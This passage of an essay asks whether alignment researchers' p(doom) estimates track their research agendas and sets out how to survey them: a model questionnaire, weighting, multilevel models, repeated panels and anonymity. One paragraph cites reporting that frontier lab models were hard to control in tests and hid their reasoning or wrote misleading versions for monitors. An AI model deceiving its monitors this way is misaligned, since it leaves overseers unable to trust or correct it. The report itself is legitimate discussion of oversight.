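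The global result can also be explained without bias. Someone who thinks the climate is very sensitive to interference will expect severe damage from carbon dioxide and severe side effects from artificial cooling. A similar belief could connect several answers about AI. A researcher who thinks small errors in a system's goals have disastrous consequences has reason both to give a high risk estimate and to doubt methods that rely on correcting errors later.

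Heninger lists nine questions on which alignment researchers might show a general factor of doom. They include how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI system values, how well governance could work, and whether simple alignment failures will happen before catastrophic ones. He has a vague impression that many people's answers go together, but writes, "I don't have any good evidence for this". He spot-checked three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and saw no correlation, but he thought the survey was probably irrelevant because its respondents were machine learning researchers in general.

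Heninger proposes asking safety researchers many such questions and checking whether all the answers are correlated. Nine questions form 36 pairs. Some pairs should be correlated even among people who reason carefully, and researchers disagree about which. Heninger gives the example of Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who seems to think that AGI is less likely to improve explosively if it arrives soon. If gloomy answers went together across nearly all 36 pairs, including those with no obvious connection, a general factor would be a good explanation. Heninger also suggests a writing exercise, in which someone assigns a hopeful or gloomy answer to each question at random and tries to describe a plausible future that fits. If many of the 512 possible combinations are plausible, it would be strange for most researchers to believe in one of the two extremes, all hopeful or all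 gloomy.

For research agendas, the most important of the nine questions is whether small failures will come first, because the expectation that they will is also the main argument for experiments. If people answer this question from a general feeling, pessimists will doubt experiments and give high risk estimates without having reasoned from one to the other. A survey would then find the link that the popular story predicts. The Summit's weak correlation between timelines and risk is compatible with a general feeling influencing both answers, but it covers only one pair of questions, and a person could easily have good reasons for connecting those two.

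### Are people at frontier companies optimists?

Many experimenters work at companies that build the most advanced models, so anything that makes staff there hopeful could look like an effect of experimental work. Convinced pessimists may refuse to join or may resign, and those who stay often own shares and work with colleagues who made the same choice. OpenAI's low estimates in 2021 fit this explanation. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI risks. But similar proportions in universities, firms and the public sector thought that most people do not understand those risks, and AI Impacts found the same median risk estimate in industry and academia.

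More recent reporting suggests that these companies are not full of optimists. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

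Mills spoke to sources rather than running a survey, so nobody knows what share of the staff "many" refers to, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Mills does not say which research agendas her sources work on, and some of them are outside the companies. Their fear also doesn't imply a high p(doom), because a person can think that releasing a model would be dangerous and still put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if they expect the company to hold it back. Several employees seem not to expect this, since they told Mills they fear executives will put profits before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests.

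The report is still good evidence against the view that working at a frontier company reliably makes people hopeful. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to say that the products are safe, so it means more when they say the opposite. Talk of models too powerful to release can also impress investors, but that would not explain why some employees want to stop training.

A weaker version of the view could still be true. The companies may have attracted people who were more hopeful than the average alignment researcher, and test results may since have alarmed them. The 2021 estimates and the 2026 report would then both be accurate. Theorists at outside institutes have not seen the unreleased models, so people at the companies would have learned of the results first. If the results are as bad as Mills's sources suggest, experimenters at these companies could now be more worried than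 many of those theorists.

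## How to run a survey that could answer the question

Nobody knows whether experimenters at the leading companies are now more worried than theorists elsewhere, but a survey could find out. Surveyors would need a list of the people in the field, about ten questions and an analysis plan written before any answers arrive. To learn anything about cause and effect, they would also need respondents willing to answer again in later years.

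### Start from a list of people

It is better to list the people who do alignment research before inviting any of them, because an open call, though quick, gives no way to tell who didn't answer. The list can start with people who have recently written papers or forum posts, including independent researchers, who have no staff page. Staff pages add theorists who rarely publish. Someone from each agenda can then check the list for missing names.

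The Forecasting Research Institute built its expert panel in much this way. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and policy experts through the staff of research institutions. Invited experts could also recommend others, which produced 172 more invitations. The institute accepted answers from the recommended experts but left these people out when it defined the population it wanted to describe. Alignment surveyors should do the same, because people may recommend colleagues who think as they do.

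Because the institute had a list of invitees, it could compare them with the respondents. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The institute weighted the responses to correct for these imbalances. If effective altruism were the only imbalance, each respondent with such ties would count as 14 ÷ 28 = 0.5 of a person and everyone else as 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19. The weighting hardly changed the overall forecasts.

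Weights can correct only for characteristics known for everyone on the list, so surveyors should record each person's apparent agenda, employer and first year of publication. Even then, weighting theorists by employer won't help if the hopeful theorists at each employer ignored the survey.

Random sampling saves money in a large population, but alignment has too few theorists to leave any out. Everyone on the list should get an invitation, and most of them need to accept. Small groups of specialists vary a lot in how willing they are:

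- In the four panels covered by *Conducting Online Expert panels*, 91 of 119 invited people (77%) took part in the first phase, but only 56 posted comments in the second.
- For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), surveyors approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers (40%). That rate excludes anyone who refused on the spot.
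- *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020) reports that its team could identify only 32 suitable experts, of whom 15 answered. At least six of the other 17 were not known to be working on AI forecasting, so lack of interest may explain some of the silence.

Personal contact and a short questionnaire would probably raise the response rate. The Forecasting Research Institute pays its experts about $167 per survey, but each of its surveys takes far longer than a ten-question survey should.

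### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below uses the four agenda definitions given at the start, which respondents would see next to the first question. "Catastrophe" means human extinction, or humanity permanently losing control of its future, because AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend.

AGI here means an AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition adapts the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which also required the system to be on sale. That condition is worth dropping now that companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves.

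1. What percentage of your working time in the past 12 months did you spend on empirical work, interpretability, control, theoretical work, other AI safety work, and everything else?
2. What was your main line of work in each earlier year since you entered the field?
3. Suppose a funder has an extra $100 million for alignment research over the next five years. What percentage should go to each of the four agendas? ("Don't know" is allowed.)
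4. By what year do you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that at least one developer has AGI? ("Already" and "never" are allowed.)
5. Taking everything into account, what is the probability of a catastrophe before 1 January 2050?
6. Suppose a developer builds AGI before 1 January 2040. What is the probability of a catastrophe before 1 January 2050?
7. Make the same assumption as in question 6. Suppose also that from 1 January 2028, ten times as many people as today work full-time on technical alignment, with no direct change in laws or in competition between developers. What is the probability of a catastrophe before 1 January 2050?
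8. Who is your main employer, and when did you start there?
9. In what year did you first spend most of your working time on AI safety?
10. What did you assume about governments and AI companies when you answered question 5?

Questions 1 to 3 keep current work, past work and preferences apart, and dividing a fixed sum forces people to compare agendas.

Question 6 removes much of the effect of timelines from the risk estimate, and its 2040 cut-off leaves at least ten years for a catastrophe to happen. Comparing it with question 7 shows how much a person expects technical research to reduce the risk. Suppose two researchers both answer 40% to question 6, but one answers 10% to question 7 and the other 35%. They agree about the danger but disagree about how much it would fall with more research. A survey with only question 5 could miss this disagreement.

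Experts can answer conditional questions of this kind, and their answers depend heavily on the conditions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk. If organisations and governments continued their existing practices, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10%.

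The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has now also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, though without a breakdown by research agenda. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

An online form can also catch inconsistent answers. Someone who gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and answers 40% to question 6 should answer at least 0.9 × 40% = 36% to question 5. If they enter 10%, the form can flag the mismatch and let them change any of the three answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) had to exclude 12 machine learning researchers whose estimates didn't rise over time as cumulative probabilities must.

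### Test the wording

Surveyors should first test the questions on a few people from each agenda and ask them to think aloud. One reader of CaML's polls could take "post-AGI" to mean a world that had already arrived or one that never would, depending on the definition, so their answers to some statements could have ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Another voter changed an answer considerably after a comment clarified the question. Former alignment researchers and recent research fellows would make good testers, because using them doesn't reduce the number of people left to survey.

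A trial run can also reveal technical faults. Zhang and colleagues found that part of their sample had received a survey with questions missing, and sent out a corrected version about five months after the original closed. In a fast-moving field, answers given five months apart may not be comparable.

Some wording problems appear only in the results, and random assignment can expose them. Half the respondents on each agenda could see the definition of catastrophe above. The other half could see one that blames "human inability to control advanced AI", which is close in meaning but might strike control researchers differently. Suppose the averages came out like this:

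| | "Goals their developers did not intend" | "Human inability to control" | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Control researchers | 25% | 37% | 12 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 5 points | |

Theorists look more worried under either wording, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which one people saw. A survey with only the first wording would have reported a 15-point gap, with no sign that the wording affected it.

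This check needs many respondents, because detecting a difference between two gaps takes four times as many people as detecting a single gap of the same size. If a survey with 90 people per agenda can reliably detect a 10-point gap, it can reliably detect an effect of wording on that gap only if the effect is at least about 20 points. Finding no effect is therefore only weak reassurance, and it makes sense to test one important phrase instead of several.

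Every respondent should get the timeline question in the same form. The effect of asking for years instead of probabilities is already well established, so splitting the sample in half to measure it again is unnecessary.

### Choose the analysis before seeing the answers

Surveyors should publish their plan before sending the first invitation. The plan should name one main comparison. For the group claim, the natural choice is the difference in average answers to question 5 between people who spend most of their time on theory and people who spend most of it on empirical work. All other comparisons, including those involving timelines or other pairs of agendas, are secondary.

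The plan should also state the smallest gap worth detecting. Ten percentage points is a reasonable choice, since a smaller gap would hardly justify calling experimenters the optimists and theorists the pessimists. If the 95% confidence interval then runs from −3 to 8 points, the survey has ruled out a gap of 10 points in either direction. An interval from −8 to 16 would be inconclusive, and the surveyors should report it as such rather than as a finding of no difference.

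Analysing timelines involves more choices than analysing risk estimates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts usually fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Comparing the median of the 50% years in each group is simpler. The median can also include answers of "never", which count as later than any date.

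Plans sometimes need to change. Zhang and colleagues changed how they combined forecasts after publishing their plan, but they disclosed the change and also reported the results of the original method.

#### A model that takes account of employers

Colleagues tend to give similar answers, so 140 answers from 14 employers contain less information than 140 from unconnected people. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points among employers' averages and 20 points among individuals at the same employer. Differences between employers then account for 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 20% of the variance. With ten respondents per employer, the margin of error around the overall average is as wide as it would be with 140 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 50 independent answers.

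A multilevel model handles this by letting each employer have its own average. For one respondent, it might be

risk = *a* + *u* + *b* × own theory share + *c* × employer's theory share + *e*.

Here *a* is the starting level for the whole field, *u* is how far the respondent's employer departs from what the rest of the model predicts, and *e* is whatever remains. The respondent's own theory share is the fraction of their time they spend on theory, from 0 to 1, and the employer's share is the average among its staff. The most interesting number is *b*, the expected gap between two people at the same employer, one who does only theory and one who does none.

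Including the employer's share prevents a difference between organisations from being mistaken for a difference between colleagues. In the earlier invented example, theorists made up 80% of the staff at organisation A and 20% at B, and the risk estimates were 60% at A and 15% at B. The fitted *b* would be 0, and *c* would be 75 points, which accounts for the whole 45-point gap because 75 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 45.

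The model also gives less weight to an employer's answers when there are few of them, so one very worried person can't make a whole organisation look worried. With the standard deviations above, an employer's estimate is a fifth of the way from the model's prediction to the average answer if it has one respondent, and four-fifths of the way if it has 16.

Analysts can add terms for year of entry and timeline. They should still report the unadjusted gap first, because the group claim is about whether the groups differ, whatever the reason. *b* can be zero even when research agendas change beliefs, as in the case of people who move to join like-minded colleagues.

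### Ask the same people again

Asking the same people every year shows whether their beliefs moved before or after they changed agenda, which a single survey cannot.

Suppose surveyors question a group of experimenters in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and some of the experimenters move into theory between the second and third surveys. The table shows average risk estimates for those who stayed and two possible results for those who moved.

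| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in empirical work | 20% | 23% | 25% |
| Moved to theory, result 1 | 20% | 35% | 37% |
| Moved to theory, result 2 | 20% | 23% | 35% |

In result 1, the experimenters who later moved to theory became 15 points more worried before the move, compared with 3 points for those who stayed. After the move, both groups rose by 2 points. The extra worry came before the move, so working on theory can't have caused it. In result 2, both groups rose by 3 points before the move, and afterwards the movers rose by 12 points and the others by 2. The extra 10 points came after the change of agenda, as they would if theoretical work or new colleagues made people more pessimistic.

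A survey in 2029 alone would show movers at 37% or 35%, which wouldn't be enough to tell the two histories apart. Even three surveys would leave some doubt. Someone might read a lot of theory in the evenings, grow worried and only then change jobs, which would look like result 1 although theory had changed their mind. The time shares in question 1 would catch this only if the reading counted as work. In result 2, a frightening model release might have affected the movers more than the rest.

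Surveying the same people each year also reduces the number of respondents needed. If their answers in successive years have a correlation of 0.8, measuring a change takes a fifth as many people as it would with a new sample each time. But few researchers will move into theory in any given year. With eight movers, and the same correlation and spread of answers, the margin of error around their average change would be more than 10 points either way.

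#### Telling real changes from noise

People may answer the same question differently even when their views haven't changed. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a consistent panel may help distinguish real changes of mind from this noise. An average can conceal large individual changes. In the first and eighth surveys of its panel, about nine months apart, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Surveyors could measure the noise by asking a few dozen people the same questions again after two weeks, when few of them will have changed their minds.

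#### Keeping people in the panel

People leaving a panel can create a false trend. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports four waves of interviews with museum staff about AI, over which the number of participants fell from 23 to 19. Those who dropped out included the only two collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. Resistance seemed to soften in later interviews, possibly in part because these two had left. In an alignment panel, theorists would look more hopeful each year if the most pessimistic ones kept leaving the field. Surveyors should therefore keep questioning people after they leave the field, and compare the first answers of those who stay in the panel with the first answers of those who drop out.

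Few surveys of AI researchers have tried to question the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents of a 2016 survey three years later. They received 84 responses and could match and use 49 of them, or 14% of the original group. The year by which these 49 people, combined, gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant with so few people.

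The Forecasting Research Institute has done much better with regular contact and payment. The number of completed expert surveys fell by 23% between its first survey and its second, then by only 4% between the second and the third. It reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth. It doesn't count the experts separately, but at least 204 of the 264 were experts, because only 60 superforecasters had taken part in the early surveys. Since 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, the panel kept at least 60% of the experts who answered the first.

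According to NIMLAS (2026), a research network on long-running surveys, these surveys lose participants when surveyors can't locate them, contact them, or persuade them to continue. Alignment researchers often change jobs and lose their work email addresses, so surveyors can easily reduce the first problem by asking for a personal address at the start.

Repeated surveys can also change the people who take them. The museum researchers warn that yearly interviews may have led participants to pay more attention to AI or rehearse a neat story about how their views had developed. One check is to leave a random group of experimenters out of the first survey and add them to the second. If they answer like the experimenters who have already taken part, the first survey probably had little effect. There are too few theorists to run this check on them.

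With a panel, surveyors can also test whether a gap closes when people hear the other side. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Sharing reasons before collecting the first answers would spoil the main comparison, because it could bring the groups' answers closer together. Afterwards, surveyors could show theorists and experimenters each other's reasons and ask both groups again. If the gap shrank, some of the disagreement probably came from arguments or evidence that one side hadn't seen.

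### Protect people who are easy to identify

Removing names does little to hide people in a field this small. A company may have only one theorist who started in 2019, and colleagues will know who it is. In Bensinger's published data, only two people named the Center for Human-Compatible AI or Berkeley as their employer, so either could identify the other's answers if they knew who else had taken part.

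A panel can't be fully anonymous, because someone has to match each person's answers from year to year. An outside organisation could keep the names and give the analysts only code numbers. It should also use the first page to ask for permission to publish, before respondents see the risk questions, so that their answers can't influence whether they agree.

A common safeguard is to publish a combination of characteristics only if at least five people share it. Four types of employer and three periods of entry make 12 combinations. Twenty theorists would average fewer than two per combination, so the public data would have to drop one of the two characteristics for theorists. Even a group of five may not be safe, because if all five answered above 80%, everyone who knows them learns roughly what each one thinks.

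Repeating a survey can also reveal individual answers, even if only averages are published. Suppose five theorists at an institute give an average risk estimate of 30% one year. A sixth joins, and the published average for all six rises to 40%. If the other five haven't changed their answers, the newcomer must have answered 6 × 40 − 5 × 30 = 90%. Surveyors need to check each new release against all the earlier ones.

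If these protections remove employer from the public data, outside researchers can't check whether it explains a gap, and it is one of the most important alternative explanations. A reasonable compromise is to publish broad categories along with the analysis code, and to let other researchers submit their own code to run on the full data. They would receive the results but not the individual records.

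Saeri and colleagues made their data public but reported the experts' contributions only in aggregate, and they let participants choose whether to be credited by name. That works well with 272 experts from many fields. In an alignment survey of 20 theorists, a list of participants would make each answer much easier to trace, so the survey should probably not publish one.

Surveyors might try to avoid the problem by asking respondents what their colleagues believe, which feels less revealing than giving their own views. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that researchers often use such questions to get more honest answers. But AE Studio's respondents misjudged their colleagues' optimism and timelines, so in this field the answers might again measure only the popular story.
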